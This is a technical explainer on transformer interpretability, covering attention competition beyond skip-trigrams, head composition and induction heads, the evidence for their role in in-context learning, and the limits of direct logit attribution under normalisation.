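A one-layer model with two heads can solve the task. Both heads give Q a very low score, and treat the other characters as follows:

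| Character | First head's score | First head writes | Second head's score | Second head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | nothing | very high | nothing |
| B | very high | nothing | very low | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |

On "BDQ", the first head puts nearly all its attention on B and writes nothing. The second head attends to D instead and writes T, which is correct. On "ADQ", the second head attends to A and writes nothing, while the first attends to D and writes F. D has opposite effects in the two strings because the character before it determines which head attends to it.

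A head's attention weights must add up to one. When one token gets more, the others get less, so what a token contributes depends on which other tokens are present. Shlegeris argued that for any limit on the number of tokens in a pattern, some one-layer models compute functions that no sum of such patterns can match.

He also described how this might matter in a real language model. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles but turn off in computer code by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing. Someone who searched the tables for skip-trigrams would find the noun suggestions but not the role of the keywords, because the keywords' OV entries are close to zero. In Shlegeris's view, we understand a parameter only if we can tell what it does without looking at the other parameters or the data, which we can't do for attention scores.

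### What remains of the skip-trigram account

Chris Olah, who led the work on the framework, replied that he saw the effect as competition between skip-trigrams. The QK table records how strongly each pattern competes for attention, much as a table of binding affinities records how strongly proteins bind to each other. The affinities aren't wrong just because one protein can block another. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete, but hadn't realised that competition could produce the behaviour in Shlegeris's example. He added that "independent" in the paper referred to the heads, not the skip-trigrams within a head.

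The two agree on the mathematics. The equation with two tables per head and a softmax is exact, and anyone with the tables and the corresponding terms for position can compute the output on any prompt. Shlegeris is right, though, that a list of large entries doesn't show how the model will behave. "Competition between skip-trigrams" accurately describes what happens in his example, but applying it to a prompt means going through all the visible tokens, which reading off skip-trigrams was supposed to avoid.

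Some predictions hold however the tokens compete for attention. A head's effect on a logit is an average of OV entries with positive weights, so it always lies between the smallest and largest entries among the visible tokens. The "keep in bay" prediction also holds, because competition changes how much attention "keep" receives but not the ratio between its effects on the "mind" and "bay" logits.

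The effect of adding a token to the prompt is less predictable. Suppose a head currently adds $m$ to a logit, and a new token with OV entry $v$ receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention. The head then adds $(1-\alpha)m + \alpha v$, a change of $\alpha(v-m)$. If $m > v$, the new token lowers the logit even if $v$ is positive.

How well skip-trigrams describe a trained model therefore depends on which tokens occur together in its data, which can't be determined from the weights alone. Shlegeris described the results of one informal attempt to measure the fit in a language model as decent but not excellent. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining heads in large models. It follows the same principle as earlier tools that display a unit's activity over the full range of data.

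### Competition in trained models

Shlegeris built his two heads by hand, though he expected training to produce them easily. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a similar mechanism that arose in training. The task was to name the pair formed by two numbers between 1 and 4 that appeared earlier in a sequence. A one-layer model with two heads learned it perfectly. The first head attends only to "2" if there is one, otherwise to "3", then "4", then "1". The second head uses the reverse order.

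If the sequence contains "3" and "4", the first head attends to "3". This means that there is no "2", so the head promotes the pairs of "3" with "1", "3" and "4". The second head attends to "4", which rules out "1", so it promotes the pairs of "4" with "2", "3" and "4". The correct pair, "3" and "4", is the only one that both heads promote. Each head's output therefore carries information about a token it doesn't attend to.

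Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on a symbolic version of the Mary-and-John task. Each sequence has a start marker, two names, one of those names again and an end marker. The model must then give the name that occurred only once. A model with one head gave each name a probability of about 0.5, while a model with two heads and the same number of parameters was always right. But there are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model would handle anything new.

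The split explains why one head isn't enough, at least if the head treats all names alike. Such a head has to be a copying head, because otherwise it would favour names that aren't in the prompt. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be its attention weights on the three name positions. If the second name is repeated, the head favours the correct name only if $w_1 > w_2 + w_3$. If the first is repeated, the condition is $w_2 > w_1 + w_3$. Adding these gives $0 > 2w_3$, which is impossible because attention weights are positive. A second head can solve this by subtracting the incorrect name. In Adhikari's model, the first head's output lies mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's lies mostly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's, so the incorrect name roughly cancels when the outputs are added.

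Adhikari presents the task as beyond bigram and skip-gram models, and the result as a continuation of Shlegeris's argument. The first claim is true only if the skip-grams ignore position. If each name gains one point for appearing in the first or second place and loses one for appearing in the third, the right answer scores 1 and every other name scores 0. A sum of single-token scores therefore solves this task, but not the one with four strings. Without position vectors, the two-head model reached an accuracy of only about 70%.

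Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated. The QK circuit of a one-layer model can't select the unrepeated name directly, because the score of an earlier token depends only on that token, its position and the current token. For a given pair of names, the ratio of attention between the first and the second must therefore be the same whichever one is repeated. But the maps that show the pattern are averages over many name pairs, and the softmax can produce the pattern in those averages. When a name with a high score is repeated, the softmax divides attention between its two occurrences, so on average the name that occurs once gets more.

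In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. For each feature in a head's output, they searched for skip-gram rules such as "If … then". This rule predicts that the feature is active whenever "then" is the current token and "If" appeared earlier, regardless of what else is in the text.

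About 100 rules were enough to describe most of the features well, although the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, however, because half the examples were those that activated a feature most strongly and the other half were random texts in which it was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample rarely includes near misses, meaning texts that match a rule but don't activate the feature. Competition for attention would produce near misses of this kind.

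They therefore searched separately for "distractors", tokens that attract more attention than the source token in a rule but don't promote the feature. One feature in the first layer responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If the address contains "twitter", that token gets a higher attention score than "://". Its direct effect on the feature is close to zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so it suppresses the feature almost entirely by drawing attention away from "://", like the Python keywords in Shlegeris's example. The paper says in one place that over a fourth of features have a distractor as early as the first layer, and in another that over a third do.

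Distractors appeared in 5–25% of the texts that matched a rule, and on average the features were less active in those texts. When Friedman and colleagues added a distractor word to the start of a text, activity fell, and each extra copy reduced it further. Any added word would take some attention, so part of this drop may not be specific to distractors. The researchers also found features that depend on counts, including one that is more active when "games" has appeared several times. Skip-trigrams thus seem a useful first approximation for the early layers of GPT-2 small, but the exceptions are common enough to matter.

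In deeper models, the QK circuit acts on a stream that already contains the outputs of earlier layers, so a table of token pairs no longer describes the circuit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace tokens with features. Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of the stream vectors at the current position and an earlier one, with $W_{QK}$ in between. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position.

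The feature-pair method was developed because explanations with frozen attention often left out the main step. When asked which year the Second World War ended and given three options, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The explanation with frozen attention was that the model had attended to the "B" in the list, which did not explain why it chose that option. The feature pairs showed that the relevant heads attend to positions where a "correct answer" feature is active.

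Kamath and colleagues tested some of these accounts by changing the features. The model normally answers "grand" to a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small). When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict synonyms such as "faible". This supports the claim that those features direct the heads' attention.

The method explains the scores but not the softmax that follows. Kamath and colleagues note that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others. Their method gives the scores at all positions, including negative contributions, but they still have to find the important ones by hand.

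## Composition of heads and the prediction of induction

Heads in different layers can interact through the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. A later head reads the stream through three matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries, and so where it attends from the current position.
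- In K-composition, it changes the keys, so a position can attract attention because of something other than its own token.
- In V-composition, it changes the values, and so the information that the later head moves.

GPT-2 small uses at least two of these kinds of composition in the Mary-and-John task. As *Talking Heads* (2024) describes the circuit, a "duplicate token head" attends from the second "John" to the first, and its output changes the values of a later "inhibition head" (V-composition). The inhibition head then changes the queries of the name movers (Q-composition) so that they attend less to "John".

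### Expanding a two-layer model

Take the simplified model again, without MLPs, normalisation or biases, and give it a second attention layer. Let $E = TW_E$ be the starting stream. After the first layer, the stream is

$$X_1 = E + \sum_{f} O^f, \qquad O^f = A^f E\, W_{OV}^f$$

where $f$ runs over the first-layer heads and $O^f$ is the output of head $f$. Each second-layer head $g$ then adds $A^g X_1 W_{OV}^g$. Substituting for $X_1$ and multiplying by the unembedding gives the logits:

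$$E W_U + \sum_{h} A^h E\,W_{OV}^h W_U + \sum_{f,g} A^g A^f E\,W_{OV}^f W_{OV}^g W_U$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads of both layers. With 12 heads in each layer, the sum has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through two heads.

A path through two heads has the same form as an ordinary head, with attention pattern $A^g A^f$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^f W_{OV}^g$. Elhage and colleagues call this path a virtual attention head, and it is the explicit form of V-composition. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back.

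Two heads in different layers can form a virtual head, and GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs but only 144 heads. Elhage and colleagues speculated that large models might use virtual heads for small pieces of information, such as whether a text is in the past tense, which would waste most of an ordinary head's capacity.

The expansion of the logits takes the attention weights as given. In the second layer these weights depend on what the first layer wrote, so they need an expansion of their own. Before scaling and softmax, the attention scores of head $g$ are

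$$X_1 W_{QK}^g X_1^{\top} = E W_{QK}^g E^{\top} + \sum_f O^f W_{QK}^g E^{\top} + \sum_f E W_{QK}^g (O^f)^{\top} + \sum_{f,f'} O^f W_{QK}^g (O^{f'})^{\top}$$

The first term compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The second term is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the last combines them. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to extra heads the way V-composition does, because the scores still have to pass through the softmax.

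### How an induction head works

Both expansions are identities, so they only list what a two-layer model could do. Elhage and colleagues found that several second-layer heads in a trained model used K-composition to continue repeated sequences, and they named these heads induction heads.

Suppose the text so far is "red fox saw red". A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream, in directions separate from those that hold the position's own token. The induction head computes its keys from these directions:

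| Position | Token | Key built from | Matches the query "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing | no |
| 2 | fox | red | yes |
| 3 | saw | fox | no |
| 4 | red | saw | no |

At position 4, the induction head builds its query from the current token, "red". This query best matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit reads the token at position 2, "fox", and raises that token's logit. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and writes almost nothing.

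The third term of the expansion contains this mechanism. If $f$ is the previous-token head, its contribution to the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$e_i\, W_{QK}^g (W_{OV}^f)^{\top} e_{j-1}^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ is the starting vector at position $i$. The score at $j$ depends on the token at $j-1$, which is impossible in a one-layer model.

An induction head uses what followed a token earlier in the same text, so it should also work on sequences that never occur in training. The copying heads of one-layer models rely instead on what usually follows a token in the training data.

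### Testing the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues tested this prediction by drawing a sequence of tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeating it three times. The ordinary statistics of language cannot help a model predict such text. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token.

This is good evidence about what the heads do, but a different mechanism could pass the same test. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report signs of such a mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions to the current one. The induction head then uses Q-composition to turn those positions into a query for the positions that follow them. On repeated random tokens, its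 attention pattern would look the same under either mechanism.

A second test therefore used the weights. If the account above is right, an induction head's OV matrix must have mostly positive eigenvalues, because the head copies tokens. The same must be true of the matrix that compares the current token with the predecessor of each earlier token, because the head has to match identical tokens. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues on both matrices.

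Elhage and colleagues considered whether the test was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition, and part of the test uses the same K-composition term. They answered that a large term need not be positive. For example, reversing the sign of the previous-token head's output matrix leaves the measured amount of composition unchanged but makes every positive eigenvalue of the matching table negative, so the later head would avoid matches. The test could therefore have failed. However, like the eigenvalue measure for one-layer models, it shows matching or copying only on average.

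The third test concerned virtual heads. No single one seemed important, but 144 small effects might add up. A virtual head exists only in the expanded equations, so there is no activation to delete. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all paths above a given length by running the model repeatedly on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
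3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The logits now include paths through one head.
4. Repeat. Each further run allows paths through one more head.

In a two-layer model, the fourth run reproduces the original output exactly. The loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The difference in loss between successive runs gives the marginal effect of each path length. Paths through two heads had only a small effect, and among the single-head paths, those through the second layer had the largest effect.

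Because this test holds the attention patterns fixed, it measures only V-composition. The second-layer patterns still reflect whatever Q- and K-composition produced them. The result also applies to one small model, and the example from the Mary-and-John circuit shows that V-composition can matter in a larger one.

### Further evidence from other models

The mechanism implies that induction should fail without previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating 8 or 9 such heads reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction task from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B. These drops are weak evidence because the starting accuracies were so low. In a third model, OLMoE, ablating randomly chosen heads also removed most of the accuracy.

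*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) gives clearer evidence from small models trained on a task that requires matching and copying. The loss dropped between training steps 120 and 200, while the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads. One-layer models failed at the task.

Masked diffusion models, which fill in masked positions using the text on both sides, are a more unusual case. A masked position contains only the mask token, so it can't supply "red" as a query. If such a model performs induction, an earlier head has to write a neighbouring token into the query as well as the key. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found this combination of Q- and K-composition. Some heads matched on the previous token and others on the next one, which is useful only in a model that has access to text on both sides.

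### The error in the composition diagram

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant weight matrices of each pair and measured the size of the product. For K-composition between a first-layer head $f$ and a second-layer head $g$, the score in the notation used here is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^g (W_{OV}^f)^{\top} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^g \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^f \rVert_F}$$

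where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The resulting diagram showed only K-composition, and only with a single first-layer head. From this they concluded that most heads in the model did not compose and were roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

After publication, they found a bug in the library that had computed the norms. To save time, the library moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This is allowed for eigenvalues, since $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero ones, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, take

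$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $AB = B$, which has norm 1, while $BA$ is zero.

The faulty score measured whether a later head builds its query from the same directions that the earlier head copies from. An induction head should do this when it matches against a previous-token head, so the score detected induction but missed most other composition.

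The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original. Its main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous token. The correction removed the main support for the claims that composition involves only one first-layer head and that most heads don't compose.

The K-composition with the previous-token head is as important in the corrected diagram as in the original. The bug affected no other diagram, so the random-token and eigenvalue tests remain valid. The finding that virtual heads had little effect on the loss also remains valid, because the ablation procedure didn't use the composition score. Elhage and colleagues did not report a comparable ablation for Q-composition.

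*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that even a correctly computed composition score doesn't purely measure whether two heads use the same subspace, because it also depends on how strongly the matrices stretch different directions. The score can still be useful for following one pair of heads over time. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked it in a two-layer model and found that K-composition between the future previous-token heads and the future induction heads increased as the induction circuit formed.

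Independent work also suggests that induction heads do more than match one preceding token. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a replication in a comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models, Redwood replaced the attention scores of a head with idealised ones and measured how much of the loss from ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. (Redwood's researchers later examined induction heads more rigorously with causal scrubbing, a method for testing whole circuits.)

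Some of the missing quarter may come from heads that spread their attention over partial matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows mathematically that the circuit can then behave like the smoothing methods of older language models. These methods combine statistics from longer and shorter contexts and leave some probability for continuations that have not yet occurred.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

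Induction heads let a model use information from its prompt without changing its weights, a simple form of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined an induction head by its behaviour because the weights of large models were too hard to analyse directly. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

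"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. A larger difference means the model gains more from the additional text. The paper studies 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and gives six arguments.

The first argument was that induction heads formed at the same time as the measure rose. In every model with at least two layers, both happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The measure rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed almost constant, and the loss curve had a visible bump in the same period. One-layer models showed none of this. The models' errors also changed as expected from induction. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the transition, the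 models were better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at predicting this first "Potter".

Olsson and colleagues call the transition a phase change and point out that its timing is only correlational evidence. Other heads that depend on composition might form in the same period, and large models have more capacity for them.

The second argument came from changing the architecture. If induction requires two layers only because the keys must contain the previous token, then supplying that information directly should remove the requirement. The altered models used the key

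$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head and $\sigma$ is a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This was a risky prediction, and it came true. However, the change would also help any other mechanism that needs to know the preceding token.

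The third argument, from ablation, is the strongest. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning, because context can help more when a model is worse at ordinary prediction. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models because testing every head would have taken too much compute.

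For large models, they showed instead that some induction heads do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the next word to translate when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines with the same pattern of word categories, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. Both heads also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens. The fifth argument was that the mechanism found in small models could produce such behaviour if it matched abstract features instead of tokens. The heads that Gao and Gao studied, which attend to examples of the matching class, are similar. The sixth argument was that large models resembled small ones in all the measurements, so the same explanation might apply to both.

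Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Even the "medium" rating for the last claim seems too high, because the measure may miss much of what large models learn from a prompt. After the phase change, a two-layer model scored about as well on this measure as the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was better at every position, but most of its advantage appeared within the first ten tokens.

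### What later work changed

The main revision comes from distinguishing two meanings of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a longer text helps prediction. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

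They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. The two groups contained mostly different heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other.

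The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads had affected earlier ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as little as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The two results are compatible because they use different measures, but induction heads don't seem to be the main cause of few-shot learning in larger models.

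Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, appear to find the opposite. In a one-billion-parameter model, ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered few-shot performance on simple tasks by 19.5%, while ablating random heads lowered it by 4%. They didn't spare induction heads that were also function-vector heads, so the larger drop may come from those heads. They also added repeated random sequences to the training data to encourage induction. In their two smaller model sizes, this made induction heads appear in earlier layers but did not reliably improve few-shot performance.

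*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's comparison on three models with about 3 billion parameters. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the improvement between early and late tokens. Two of the models reused computations, one by duplicating layers during training and the other by applying the same layers twice, and both depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. In the model with duplicated layers, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two early ones.

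Ablating heads in a finished model can't show whether induction heads were necessary earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and suggested that induction might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a one-billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. They left a token out of the training loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens.

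Accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended up 66% lower than in an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps. Only one of the 128 heads ever strongly showed the attention pattern of induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and there was no abrupt transition. Several of the remaining heads with this pattern lowered the logit of the token they attended to, so they had the QK circuit of an induction head without its OV circuit.

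The model could still learn tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, such as giving "Cairo" for "Egypt" after two other countries with their capitals. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the model scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. It also developed function-vector heads. This kind of learning therefore does not require induction heads to form abruptly, although it might require a small amount of induction, since the training reduced copying without eliminating it.

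Olsson and colleagues' measure jumped early in training in the ordinary model but got worse in the new one. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only positions where copying could not give the right token, the jump in the ordinary model disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 therefore seems to be mainly the moment when models learn to copy.

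A single measurement may not show how much a model depends on its copying heads. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through training on prompts where copying from the context and answering correctly led to different answers. The heads that most favoured the copied answer directly contributed up to 0.71 nats to its advantage after 9 billion tokens, but less than 0.10 nats by 336 billion. Yet silencing the copying heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion, so they remained active late in training even though their direct contribution was small.

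## The direct contribution of each component to the answer

A component can affect an answer directly, by adding a vector to the residual stream that changes the answer's logit, or indirectly, by changing what later components add. Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures only the direct effect, splitting the final logit difference into one number per component. Because it needs only a single run of the model, researchers often use it to choose which heads to study.

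### Deriving the formula

Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. It is the sum of the starting vector $e$, the head outputs $a_i$ and the MLP outputs $m_l$. A model with RMSNorm divides $x$ by $\rho$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If the vector $\gamma$ holds the gains and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, the logit difference between answers $y$ and $y'$ is

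$$\frac{\gamma \odot x}{\rho}\cdot(u_y - u_{y'}) = \frac{w \cdot x}{\rho}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$$

Replacing $x$ with its terms gives the form that Gao and Gao use:

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{w\cdot e + \sum_i w\cdot a_i + \sum_l w\cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

The DLA of head $i$ is $w\cdot a_i/\rho$. In a model with LayerNorm, one first subtracts the mean of each term's entries from that term, and the learned offset adds a constant.

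The formula breaks down one logit difference exactly. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls the fixed divisor an approximation, which is correct when someone uses the formula to predict what would happen if a component had written something else, because $\rho$ would also change.

### From heads to source tokens

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its DLA splits further. If the head attends to position $j$ with weight $\alpha_j$ and the value vector there is $v_j$, that position contributes

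$$\frac{\alpha_j \, (w \cdot v_j W_O)}{\rho}$$

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums such terms over spans of text to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token. Each term measures the contribution of a position, not strictly of the word there, because by the later layers the vector at that position may also contain information that earlier heads moved from other positions.

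*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses the split to find heads that retrieve facts from long texts. Earlier methods selected heads that attend to the token the model then outputs, so they miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", the person the text connects with the tower. The new score is a head's total contribution to the correct answer from the relevant passage minus its contribution from the rest of the text, adjusted for length.

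The researchers tested the score by ablation, replacing the selected heads' queries with average ones so that where these heads attended no longer depended on the current query. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method reduced it to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference.

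A control score was used to test how much of this success comes from measuring what the heads write. It made the same comparison between passage and surroundings but used only the attention weights. Ablating its top 50 heads did less damage in Qwen3-8B, leaving an overlap of 0.148. The two scores did about equally well in two of the other five models, and in Gemma-3-27B ablating the control's heads did more damage. Including the output therefore made the selection more reliable across models, but did not improve it in every one.

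The test may be circular, since removing heads that write the answer is bound to lower the answer's logit. To address this, the paper reports ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which it describes as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the passage. Performance stayed near the baseline. This control is weaker than it looks, because a head also gets a negative score if it lowers the answer's logit from inside the passage, and removing such a head should not hurt performance.

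The scores are also less informative about single heads than about groups. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were among the top ten by activation patching.

Both papers leave normalisation out of their formulas. Omitting $\rho$ doesn't change the ranking of components on one prompt, because $\rho$ divides every component's contribution by the same number, but omitting the gains can, because they alter the direction of $w$.

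### A worked example

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the starting vector is $(1,0)$, head A writes $(2,1)$, head B writes $(-1,1)$ and an MLP layer writes $(0,2)$. Let $w = (1,1)$. The starting vector and the three writes sum to $(2,4)$, so $\rho = \sqrt{(4+16)/2} = \sqrt{10}$ and the logit difference is $6/\sqrt{10} = 1.90$.

Head A's DLA is $3/\sqrt{10} = 0.95$, half of the total. Removing head A's output leaves a sum of $(0,3)$ and lowers the divisor from 3.16 to 2.12. The logit difference becomes $3/2.12 = 1.41$, a drop of 0.48 rather than 0.95.

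A third measure uses the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change. For the normalised logit difference $g(x) = w\cdot x/\rho$, it is

$$\nabla g(x) = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(w - \frac{w\cdot x}{x \cdot x}\,x\right)$$

In the example this is $(0.4, -0.2)/\sqrt{10}$, and its dot product with head A's output is 0.19. The same three calculations for every component give:

| Component | DLA | Drop if removed | Gradient times output |
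|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Head A | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Head B | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| MLP | 0.63 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Total | 1.90 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The first column, DLA, gives the share of the logit difference that comes from head A's term, at the divisor the model used. The second gives the loss if head A had written nothing and every other component had written the same as before. The third gives the rate of change. The logit difference would rise by about 0.0019 if head A's output grew by 1%.

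Only the DLA column sums to the logit difference. The gradient column always sums to zero, because scaling all the components by the same factor leaves the normalised vector unchanged.

The MLP has the second-largest DLA, but removing it would raise the logit difference from 1.90 to 2.00. Normalisation fixes the length of the vector, so the logit difference depends only on the vector's direction and can't exceed 2 in this example. Without the MLP, the sum is $(2,2)$, which points exactly along $w$ and so reaches that maximum. Adding the MLP's output increases the sum's component along $w$ but also turns the sum away from $w$, which lowers the logit difference after normalisation.

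### Splitting the effect of a change

Chlenski and colleagues' separation of the two effects of a change explains the gap between the first two columns. If a change turns the stream $x$ into $x'$ and its divisor $\rho$ into $\rho'$, the logit difference falls by

$$\frac{w\cdot x}{\rho} - \frac{w\cdot x'}{\rho'} = \underbrace{\frac{w\cdot(x-x')}{\rho}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{w\cdot x'\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-\frac{1}{\rho'}\right)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

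When one component is removed, the direct term is that component's DLA. For head A, the two terms are 0.95 and −0.47. The smaller divisor scales up the remaining components' contributions, which offsets half of the loss. For the MLP, the two terms are 0.63 and −0.74. Both terms are usually counted as part of a component's direct effect, because neither involves a change in a later attention or MLP layer.

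The indirect term is proportional to $w\cdot x'$, the part of the numerator that remains. If the other components together contribute equally to the two answers, changing the divisor has no effect. Otherwise, the term can be positive or negative. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted parts of prompts, the rescaling opposed the direct term in about half the cases, so it didn't consistently bias their results in one direction.

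### Models without LayerNorm

The discrepancy can be much larger for single heads. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) computed the first two columns of the table for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, DLA differed from the true direct effect by 49% of that effect's average size, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

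The 49% comes from attributing the logit of the correct next token, not a logit difference. A single logit includes any increase shared by all tokens' logits. This shared increase makes the indirect term larger but cancels in a logit difference, so DLA is probably more accurate for logit differences than the 49% suggests.

Baroni and colleagues mainly aimed to remove the problem by changing the model. They replaced the divisor in each normalisation step with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing all the divisors at once ruins the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. They also added a term to the training loss to make the spread of the stream similar at every position.

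The procedure worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a loss on held-out web text 0.025 higher than a copy given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. For GPT-2 small the gap was 0.067, and further training did not close it.

In the new version of GPT-2 small, the error of direct logit attribution (DLA) was exactly zero. It must be, because the two formulas are the same when the divisor is constant. The result for "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer is more informative. These neurons write large vectors that change all logits by similar amounts, so their DLA for a logit difference is close to zero. But the vectors also lengthen the residual stream, which increases the divisor, shrinks every logit difference and makes the model less confident.

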